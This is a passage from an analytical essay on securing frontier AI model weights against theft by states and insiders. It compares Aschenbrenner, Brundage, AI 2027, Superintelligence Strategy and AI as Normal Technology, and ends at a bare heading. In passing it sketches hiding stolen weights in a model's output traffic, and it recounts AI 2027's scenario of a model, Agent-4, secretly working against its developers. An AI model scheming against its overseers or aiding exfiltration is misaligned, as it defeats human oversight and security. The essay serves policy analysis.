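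So the estimate assumes that American companies would be two to four years ahead in methods if they could keep them secret. Until about 2022 researchers published nearly everything, so all developers used the same methods. Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to pull ahead once they stopped publishing. But the gap has stayed small. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and says that this has held for several years. In the formula, a six-month lead gives a factor of about 1.8. The comparison is rough because finished models reflect each developer's computing power and data as well as its methods.

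Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap stayed small because the secrets leaked, as he said they would. He quotes the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that he assumed China was downloading all American AI research every night. Outsiders have little way of checking this, and a small gap is about as consistent with constant leaks as with good researchers elsewhere reaching the same ideas on their own.

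DeepSeek provides a partial test of this argument. Aschenbrenner listed reinforcement learning among the breakthroughs without which China would be stuck once internet text ran out. Within a year, DeepSeek had published a paper on its R1 model, which used reinforcement learning much as OpenAI had demonstrated a few months before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledged that DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models in some respects, in an essay shared on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Brundage had seen no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek had even distilled OpenAI's model. However DeepSeek arrived at the method, it stayed secret for only months, which made it worth much less than 10 times more compute.

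Aschenbrenner disagrees with people who told him that stolen methods would be useless without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. He accepts that running a huge training job without failures takes this skill, but argues that Chinese companies already have it because they train large models. He thinks a person could explain the recipe for the job, such as the design of the model and how to balance its size against the amount of data, in a one-hour call. RAND's workshop participants, who worried about a conversation at a party, would probably agree.

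Aschenbrenner still believes companies can protect these secrets. Thousands of people at the companies had access to them in 2024, but he estimates that only dozens need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor that many. He cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firm's advantage. However, those firms mostly have to keep their methods from competitors, and a state that made AI its top priority would send far more capable spies. The Ding case shows that an insider may need only simple methods. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, Ding pasted Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them from Google's own network.

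Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. Fermi thought the idea absurd but agreed. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. Withholding a single result can matter a great deal when a rival has only one team working on the question and that team makes a mistake. Many AI companies now run experiments on the same questions, so a wrong result at one is less likely to mislead a whole country.

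### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for military reasons, since he thinks even a few months' head start on superintelligence could be decisive. He also wants it for safety. The leader might have to stop for six months during the most rapid period of progress to check that it could still control its systems, or spend much of its computing power on safety research. In his words, it would "cash in" part of its lead. A leader one to two years ahead could do this, but if the lead were only one to two months, any pause would let the rival overtake, and both sides would race ahead without precautions.

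AI Lab Watch draws the same link between theft and safety, arguing that if a thief can immediately take a model that speeds up research, its developer cannot put safety first without losing the race. Anthropic published its own version of the lead argument in May 2026, urging the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. That is nearly the same as Aschenbrenner's figure, although the measures The Decoder lists concern chip exports, cloud access and distillation.

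A national lead does not give any one company time to spare, though. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main type of model. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic or Google could pass it even if every Chinese developer were two years behind. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree, as quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Protecting the weights can preserve time for safety work, but the American companies would still need an agreement or a law to make them use that time.

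The size of the lead needed also depends on how much the safety work slows development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If so, a short lead would be enough for ordinary precautions, but not for the six-month halt that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

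### Why each company does too little

Aschenbrenner blames a tragedy of the commons for AI companies' failure to protect, on their own, the AGI they say they are building. Each company does what suits it, and all end up worse off. A company whose security programme slows its research by 10 per cent may fall behind its American rivals. If all of them accepted the same slowdown, none would fall behind the others and the country would keep most of its lead. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also blames misaligned incentives, and concludes that government will probably have to be involved.

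Aschenbrenner contrasts keeping 90 per cent of the speed of American research with keeping no advantage at all because everything has been stolen. How good the bargain is depends on the size of the slowdown and how long it lasts. Suppose the leader starts L months ahead, security slows its research by a fraction s, and the follower continues at its old speed without stealing anything. After T months the lead is

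L − sT

With a 12-month lead and a 10 per cent slowdown, the leader is still 9.6 months ahead after two years. With a 50 per cent slowdown, the lead is gone, just as if the follower had stolen everything. A six-month lead disappears over the same period if the slowdown reaches 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research, and Aschenbrenner offers 10 per cent as an illustration. He adds that companies would suffer more if they waited until the government imposed extreme measures on them all at once.

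### Brundage's case for protecting only the weights

Brundage gives more weight to the drawbacks of strict security. He coined "security doomer", half as a joke, for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds this view reasonable, given that Chinese hackers took millions of American security-clearance applications and that the United States and Israel sabotaged a heavily guarded Iranian enrichment plant. He also thinks some traditional security measures, applied in full, could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. A company under competitive pressure could not accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival. It also could not require everyone to have a security clearance, because many of its important staff are not American citizens.

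Brundage proposes protecting less, because he suspects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much when they pass so easily from person to person. Weights are more practical to protect because the file is large and hardly anyone needs direct access to it. Customers, and nearly all of a company's own researchers, can use a model and even adjust it through software that never gives them a copy. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which billions of people depend on every day even though the keys stay locked in special facilities.

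In his sketch of success, weights leave a data centre only if several people approve. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual sets off a review. Guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in. He would use the strictest settings for only a few models. He also wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for confidential computing and for secure software that all companies could share, so that each company does not have to solve the same problems alone.

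The comparison with keys has limits. A key is tiny and performs one narrow operation inside a sealed device, but a frontier model has to run on many chips and answer all kinds of questions. An intruder could also hide the weights in those answers. Suppose a service sends out 100 billion words a day, or about 600 gigabytes. An intruder who could disguise stolen weights as one per cent of that traffic would need about 333 days to remove a two-terabyte file, or about 33 days if they first compressed it tenfold. Limits on outgoing data are valuable because they give defenders time to notice a theft, but they do not make theft impossible.

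Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost more than building an equivalent one. He notes that the Stuxnet attack on the Iranian plant reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and that training runs would soon cost more, if they did not already. As models become more expensive, defences must therefore improve just to keep theft unattractive. A state in the kind of race that Aschenbrenner describes might pay far more than the cost of training to steal a model, because theft would also save it time.

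### Which should come first

Brundage and Aschenbrenner agree that the work is urgent. Like Aschenbrenner, Brundage expected extremely powerful systems very soon, and he thought security was not keeping up with AI progress. He debated the matter with Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, in the June 2025 CSIS podcast *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*. Aschenbrenner wanted preparation for weight security to begin at once. They disagree about where a large national effort should go first, largely because Aschenbrenner asks which loss would do the most damage soonest, while Brundage asks which loss a company can realistically prevent.

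The evidence favours Brundage on what can be prevented. RAND likewise considers methods far harder to contain than weights. DeepSeek arrived at reinforcement learning quickly, which suggests that even a well-kept secret may not last long. Brundage adds that stolen methods are useful only to someone with the hardware to apply them, and governments can control hardware more easily than conversation. He would still protect some secrets for a time. Aschenbrenner says only dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough, so a company might do this by limiting the details to them, without dividing up its whole staff.

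Aschenbrenner put secrets ahead of weights in 2024 because he expected AGI weights to be three or four years away. By the end of 2026, they are about one year away on his forecast, and models are already speeding up the research that produces their successors. His concession about GPT-4 no longer applies to the newest models, and by his own reasoning the weights should now have much of the protection that Brundage wanted for them.

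## "AI 2027" and "Superintelligence Strategy": two short-timeline views of theft

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep its most advanced AI out of China's hands. Two works from the spring of 2025 also take seriously the possibility that AI will soon do AI research largely by itself, but they treat Chinese theft differently. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how China might steal a leading model and what could follow. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that companies could stop China without sacrificing too much, and recommend protecting weights mainly from terrorists.

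### How China steals Agent-2

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Its five authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, based it on trends in computing power and AI performance, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people.

In "AI 2027", OpenBrain is at SL2 at the start of 2026 and has a model, Agent-1, that makes its algorithmic research 50 per cent faster (an R&D multiplier of 1.5). Stealing the weights would speed up China's research by nearly as much. By mid-year OpenBrain reaches SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. This is close to what Thiergart and other outsiders have estimated for real companies.

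China's intelligence services think they can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its defences. China's leaders must therefore choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, by which time OpenBrain may be too hard to break into. They decide to wait. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. In February the company shows the model to the US government, which adds security requirements to a defence contract, but too late to prevent the theft. Using an insider's access, the attackers copy the weights in many pieces, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring program detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain learns of the theft but cannot undo it.

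Russia also tries and fails, because it started too late and had not placed spies where it needed them. It regularly steals algorithmic secrets from American companies, but has no large AI project to use them in.

If a thief has only one good chance, a company benefits from improving its defences before it builds its best model. If OpenBrain had reached SL4 by the end of 2026, China would have had to settle for Agent-1 or get past much stronger defences to steal Agent-2.

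### Why China stays behind

DeepCent has a working copy of Agent-2 but not enough chips. By August 2027, it can use nearly all of China's AI computing power, but this is only about 10 per cent of the world's total, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. DeepCent's research moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, which "AI 2027" attributes mainly to the shortage of computing power. OpenBrain has also moved on to Agent-3, which it built in March with thousands of copies of Agent-2 helping in the research.

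Dean (2025), who co-wrote the story, gives the estimates behind it in a supplement, *Security Forecast*. The table shows some of them.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's R&D multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's R&D multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Security level of OpenBrain's weights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to recent secrets | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
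| Slowdown of DeepCent by US sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |

Two months after the theft, DeepCent is working at four-fifths of OpenBrain's speed. That falls to two-fifths by August and one-fifth by December. The stolen model gives DeepCent one large boost, but OpenBrain keeps building better models and has more chips to run them on.

In calendar time, DeepCent narrows OpenBrain's lead from six months in mid-2026 to two months in August 2027. Measured by research done, however, China is further behind than before it stole anything. With a multiplier of 1.5, six months of OpenBrain's work equal nine months at the ordinary pace. Between June and August 2027 its multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of its work equal between 20 and 50 months at that pace. The theft changes how long OpenBrain could stop before DeepCent caught up, which becomes important later in the story.

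AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2026 looks reasonable so far. In October 2026, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 for Anthropic, though not all of it came from AI and METR measured something slightly different from what was forecast. The forecasts for later years are much more speculative. AI 2027 said progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. In July 2025 its authors moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers back by a year and a half, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

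### How solid the security estimates are

Dean uses separate scales for weights and algorithmic secrets, and defines both more exactly than RAND does. To reach level 3 for weights, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping a criminal syndicate or an insider from stealing them in under two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of stopping such an attacker from getting more than one of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's findings. A kilobyte is about half a page of text. Dean says a thief needs about a million times less bandwidth for secrets than for weights, but his own figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes a month give a factor of two billion. The larger factor strengthens his point that secrets are harder to protect.

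Dean expects OpenBrain to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months once the US government makes this a top priority. RAND's 2024 estimate was about five years. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Dean assumes an emergency effort and help from very capable AI. If RAND's is nearer the truth, OpenBrain's later models would be vulnerable to a second theft for most of the time they were most valuable.

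Part of the evidence comes from polls at two AI security workshops. At the first, in November 2024, 78 per cent of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. When asked whether a government could reach SL5 within six months if it made AI security its top defence priority and had more than $100 billion to spend, 56 per cent disagreed. At the second, in January 2025, ten participants gave a 47 per cent chance that the US government would discover a theft within a month. Dean raised that figure for his scenario because he expected more government involvement. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, so the polls show only what a small group of specialists believed.

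The stolen file in the story is about three terabytes, while Dean's table puts frontier models at eight terabytes in December 2026 and ten in April 2027. The smaller file makes the theft easier, but at the same speed the attackers could still copy ten terabytes in less than seven hours. Slower connections would do more to stop them than a larger file. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so that copying Agent-3 would take more than three months. This slows research only a little in the story, and a real company could do it before a theft.

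"AI 2027" also addresses the complaint that strict secrecy slows research. In its story, OpenBrain can cut the number of people who know its recent methods from 2,000 to 300 within four months because AI systems now do much of their work. The government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreign staff, people whose politics look suspect, and AI safety sympathisers who might become whistleblowers. Losing them is only "somewhat costly", though one spy still keeps his access until August. Brundage's and Thiergart's objections to compartmentalisation hold for now, but they would be much weaker if research became this automated, which is also when the secrets would be most valuable.

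*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also from the AI Futures Project, tells a story similar to "AI 2027". China is again more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. The repetition shows how central the theft is to the group's thinking, but it adds no independent evidence.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenBrain uses Agent-2 for its own research and does not offer it to customers. At first, only the team that works with the model, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and China's spies know what it can do. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than the Agent-3 it has had since March.

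Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this gap to grow, because AI research is what the models do best and the company has reasons not to show outsiders that ability. The most valuable model to steal could therefore be one the public has never heard of. A company that strengthened its defences only when it released a model would leave that unreleased model without the stronger protection.

Stealing the weights of an unreleased model is worth more to a rival than stealing those of a public one. A rival can distil a public model through customer accounts, but an unreleased model has none, so the rival would have to steal the model, steal the methods, or wait.

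Release dates can also make a lead look shorter than it is. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. The authors think the real gap was longer, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 before it released o1. For the same reason, open-weight models may lag behind the best closed ones by more than the apparent six months, although a Chinese company may also have unreleased models.

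An internal model is in some ways easier to protect than a public one. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach for models that interact with the internet, and a company could in principle keep an internal model on an isolated network. But the company would still need many copies for its research. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain fills three huge data centres with copies of Agent-2 and uses two more to update the weights. Intruders could also run the model on the company's machines, without taking a copy or needing chips of their own. The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 did something like this on a small scale.

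### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They give no date for AGI, a term they consider not very useful, and prefer to watch for particular abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They worry most about autonomous research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Even if it sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year.

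Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to prevent any one country from trying this alone. From China's point of view, if an American project builds superintelligence, China may be destroyed along with everyone else if the Americans lose control of the AI, or be at their mercy if they keep control. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack first without being destroyed in return.

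A state trying to sabotage an AI project would begin by spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings. It might then secretly damage the training of a model or make its chips fail more often. If this did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten other targets. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the project could not protect itself. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in.

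"Superintelligence Strategy" lists weight theft among the covert attacks in its escalation diagram. Theft is an odd fit there because it leaves the victim's model intact and gives the thief a copy. It could deny the leader a monopoly, but it could also let the thief begin its own intelligence recursion, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Deterrence needs each side to know roughly what the other is doing. A state that can see into a rival's project can tell whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service. If very strong security hides the project, the first state has to guess, and may attack to be safe. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend against fortifying data centres. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

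The scheme depends on sabotage being easy, and *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt this. After the theft of Agent-2, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage, because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a single heavily guarded site without outside connections. Dean estimates that such attacks slow DeepCent by only 10 per cent in August 2027. In December, when American AI has become far better at hacking, they slow it by 40 per cent, but that still leaves it with a multiplier of 200 instead of about 333. These numbers are guesses, but the scenario shows how a state could protect itself against cyberattacks. The United States would then have to threaten to bomb Chinese data centres, and China might not believe the threat.

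### Why Hendrycks and colleagues protect weights mainly from terrorists

Because terrorists are harder to deter than states, Hendrycks and colleagues want to secure weights against well-financed terrorist groups. They also want to secure them against employees who might leak a model because they believe AI should be free. They reject trying to secure weights against the most capable states. This roughly matches RAND's SL3, which also covers terrorist organisations.

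"Superintelligence Strategy" argues, citing RAND, that stronger protection would take years, and that it would damage American AI. According to the paper, more than a tenth of the researchers at most of the leading companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. Removing them would send their skills abroad, and the company would still have to move its remaining staff to an isolated site. The paper predicts that such measures would fail and make China more likely to attack.

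"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that publishing a model's weights could be worse than having a superpower steal them. Published weights are permanently available to everyone, including terrorists. China has an interest in not helping terrorists build biological weapons, and the authors hope it would guard dangerous models for its own sake, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear material from others. The paper proposes banning the release of models that match expert virologists, through an international agreement, and tracking AI chips so that terrorists cannot easily assemble enough of them. The authors see this as a way to gain time to make society more resilient.

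But if Chinese intelligence copied a dangerous model, terrorists could get it from a careless laboratory or a corrupt official in China, however well the American company had guarded the original. Protecting weights from states therefore also indirectly protects them from terrorists. One possible reply is that China will soon build equivalent models anyway, which would be a good reply if China were a few months behind, but not if it were several years behind.

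"Superintelligence Strategy" shows that someone can expect dramatic progress in AI without wanting to hide it from every major power. Short timelines make a leading model more valuable, which is a reason to protect it, but they also leave less time to reach SL5. They make strict secrecy more dangerous too, if rivals would treat it as preparation for dominance. Whether to aim for SL5 therefore depends on whether a country would be safer with a lead, as Aschenbrenner argues, or with mutual vulnerability, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue.

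### Does secure AI encourage racing?

Better security could make governments try harder to win. If the loser can soon steal the winner's AGI, winning brings a short advantage and losing does little lasting harm. Secure weights make winning more valuable and losing more frightening. Let D be the difference, for one country, between being the only one with AGI and being the one without it. Let q be the chance that the loser soon steals a copy that puts the two countries level. The benefit of winning rather than losing is then

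(1 − q) × D

If security reduces q from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, the benefit rises from a fifth of D to four-fifths, so each country has four times as much at stake. The effect is smaller if the thief is short of chips, as DeepCent is, because the winner then keeps much of its advantage even if poor security lets the thief steal a copy.

The reply to this objection is Aschenbrenner's point that a company with insecure weights cannot risk slowing down. *AI 2027* illustrates the problem in September 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a new model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to stop using the model until they know more. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives hears the same argument in October. With a longer lead,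 OpenBrain could have spent several months investigating.

The objection is strongest before a race begins, because a government that expects to be able to steal AGI later has less reason to spend heavily on building it now. The reply is stronger once both sides are racing. Companies compete for customers and investors whether or not China can steal from them, so leaving the weights exposed would not stop them. Theft can also make a race worse. In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to a theft with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The hope of stealing a model does not keep China from racing in the scenario either. Its leaders begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 because they fear falling behind, while their intelligence services are already planning the theft.

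Some of the danger comes from secrecy about what a project is doing, and a company can disclose that while still protecting its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's data centre, check its code and commands, and report only whether the rival was building a forbidden kind of model. Inspectors would not need to remove the weights or learn the company's methods. The leader could stay far enough ahead to have room to slow down, and the follower would have less reason to fear a surprise. Hendrycks and colleagues call such inspections speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspecting AI.

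## "AI as Normal Technology": the argument that one stolen model changes little

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about whether to hide a leading model from China, but both think such a model could give its owner great power soon after training ends. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that power to come much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform economies over decades, because people and organisations take that long to reorganise their work around a new technology. If they are right, a country that steals the world's best model must still do most of the work of putting it to use.

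"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The essay accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. It calls itself a worldview, and describes what it treats as the median outcome without putting probabilities on it.

### Why better models change an economy slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. The third stage covers adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product or application, and diffusion, the wider process by which adoption grows. A breakthrough in methods does not remove the obstacles to the other two stages.

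AI adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. "AI as Normal Technology" cites its authors' earlier review of about 50 uses of statistics and machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check before use. Epic, a health records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

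Building applications can also take a long time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because every round put people at risk.

Even ordinary office use was modest in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

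*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparisons. It argues that AI resembles smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread widely within years, and that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own systems. The complaint about the survey is fair, and the survey is also more than two years old. But a person could start using a smartphone alone, while a hospital or ministry adopting AI has to change the way many people work together.

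### Great powers and the spread of technology

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who makes a similar argument about the rise of nations. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's 2024 review for the International Monetary Fund, Ding's book attributes a country's rise to broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. Many historians and officials have assumed instead that a country rises by dominating a few new industries.

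*The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024), an article adapted from the book, begins with Britain between about 1780 and 1840. Ding gives more weight to the use of iron machinery across many trades than to the cotton textile inventions credited in the usual account. Britain's rivals had better schools for expert scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes and similar bodies that taught practical mechanics to far more people.

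The United States overtook Britain in productivity between about 1870 and 1914 without making the most sophisticated machines. American firms used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, and by 1907 the country had more than twice as much machine power per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Technical colleges trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, and common standards for screw threads and other parts let one firm's equipment work with another's.

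Ding expects AI to follow the same course over decades, and in 2024 he thought the United States was better placed for it. It had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. In *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), he had told a congressional commission that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread technology. The university figures are now old, and publishing at a conference is a rough guide to whether a university can train engineers for industry.

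The theory covers long-run economic growth and rests on a handful of cases, none involving a machine that helped design its successor. In an interview published by the South China Morning Post, Ding contrasts the "innovation sprint" towards AGI that many in Washington imagine with a "diffusion marathon" that has no obvious finish line. Stealing a model could decide the sprint but would help the thief only a little in the marathon.

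### What a thief would gain

Neither Ding nor Narayanan and Kapoor work out what a stolen model would be worth, but their arguments suggest that it would change little by itself. The advantages in Ding's history came from trained mechanics, shared standards, and thousands of firms that had learned to use machines, none of which a spy could copy from a server. A country that stole a model's weights would still need businesses willing to change, engineers who could fit the model to each task, and enough data centres to run it for everyone.

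Suppose a country's organisations take T months to adopt a new model fully, at a steady rate, and theft gives them the model L months earlier than they would otherwise have had one as good. While adoption is under way, the theft puts them ahead by this share of the model's full benefit:

L / T

If the head start (L) is longer than the time adoption takes (T), the thief can get the whole benefit before it would otherwise have had any. With a nine-month head start and 20 years of adoption, the gain is less than 4 per cent of the full benefit. If adoption takes five years, as the comparison with smartphones might suggest, the gain is 15 per cent. This calculation is crude, but it shows why someone who expects gradual diffusion can agree that theft is easy and still not worry about it much.

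A stolen model may bring a larger gain than this argument suggests, because organisations do most of their reorganising only once. A factory owner who had rebuilt for electricity could later install a better motor quickly, and a company that already runs its work through one AI model can often switch to another in days. The delay between obtaining a model and benefiting from it is therefore longest while AI is new and shortens as AI spreads. This makes a stolen model more valuable to a country whose organisations already use AI widely.

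The argument also depends on who steals the model. If Ding was right about China, China would make poor use of it. But if China turns out to be better than the United States at adopting AI, better models may be the main American advantage, and theft would remove it, so Ding's theory would be a reason to protect the weights.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about weights

Narayanan and Kapoor mention stolen or leaked weights only twice in the 2025 essay, both times in passing. They list "theft of the weights of a proprietary model" among the shocks that society should prepare for, alongside the release of an open-weight model. Later they warn that a government relying on nonproliferation would be in trouble if weights leaked. They neither say that companies should leave weights unprotected nor specify how much protection would be worthwhile.

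Ding's article is no more specific about theft. He complains that American policymakers are "engrossed" in stopping innovations from leaking to China, but his examples are visa refusals and export controls on chips. He thinks the United States cannot cut China off from AI, because no country managed to monopolise the basic innovations of earlier industrial revolutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation in general, which they define as policy to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight releases. They argue that these policies cannot work for long, because many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper. They add that the cost of training a leading model, though high, is insignificant for a state.

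A state that can afford to train its own model may still have reason to steal one, because it may be unable to buy enough advanced chips. Brundage explained much of DeepSeek's lag this way. The claim about published methods has also weakened. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noticed signs that the industry was sharing less, and thought this might slow progress. If companies keep their best methods to themselves, a rival has more to gain by stealing them or the finished model.

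"AI as Normal Technology" also objects that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. When most computers ran Windows, one worm could spread through all of them, and the paper warns of a similar risk if many applications depend on one company's model. It favours resilience, which includes early warning systems, stronger public institutions, better defences against known threats, and funding for research on AI's risks. More controversially, it would encourage open-weight releases, although it admits that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

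Most of these objections do not apply to a company that secures its own weights. Customers can still use the model, other developers can still publish theirs, and the government does not have to decide who may do AI research. The objection about concentration applies only if security becomes so expensive that small developers have to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor even recommend least privilege, an ordinary computer security principle under which people and programs get only the access they need. RAND similarly advises giving fewer people access to the weights.

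Narayanan and Kapoor would, however, reject the kind of calculation that might justify going as far as SL5, because it depends on estimating the probability of catastrophic theft. They think nobody has a sound basis for such estimates, since there is no suitable set of past events and no precise model. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. The measures for SL2 and most of those for SL3 seem to meet this standard, because a company with valuable software needs them anyway. Isolated networks and staff housing on a guarded site are harder to justify if rivals match the model a few months later.

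### How much a few months are worth

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs and growth but thought AI's dangers were far from normal. They report his view that new models develop abilities even their developers did not predict, and that this can justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

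"AI as Normal Technology" replies mainly that restrictions delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly. Nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper sees no equivalent obstacle in AI and says that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities "within months". On that estimate, nonproliferation gains a few months at most, so the paper recommends that governments put resilience first. It calls American export controls on chips a modest measure, but one unlikely to keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach.

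The essay does not discuss stolen weights, but the same reasoning implies that protecting them from a state would also gain only a few months. This reasoning assumes that a rival's published models show how far behind it is, and that the leader is not keeping a much better model to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. It is also less convincing for small groups that could never train such a model and have to wait until someone publishes or leaks one.

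Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders more time. They mention Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations early use of a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their software, and consider it important but insufficient. A programme like this works only while attackers do not have the model. If someone stole the weights in its first week, attackers could begin searching for the same flaws before the defenders had repaired many of them. Weight security and resilience therefore support each other here, though the essay presents nonproliferation and resilience as competing for attention.

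Governments might not use the time, however. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that the United States has done little to improve resilience, which requires funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. It suggests that restrictions on a few AI companies appeal to politicians partly because the president can impose them alone. This counts against relying on either policy alone. Protecting weights for six months achieves little if hospitals keep running the same unrepaired software during that time, but a plan to repair it doesn't protect them until someone carries it out.

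"AI as Normal Technology" lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it acts before anyone has shown harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A law requiring companies to secure model weights would have the first feature. It would have the second only in part, since the company would be preventing a theft from its own premises, and it would not have the third if Congress passed it in the ordinary way. By the paper's standards, then, such a law would need less justification than requiring a licence to train models.

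### Attackers do not have to wait

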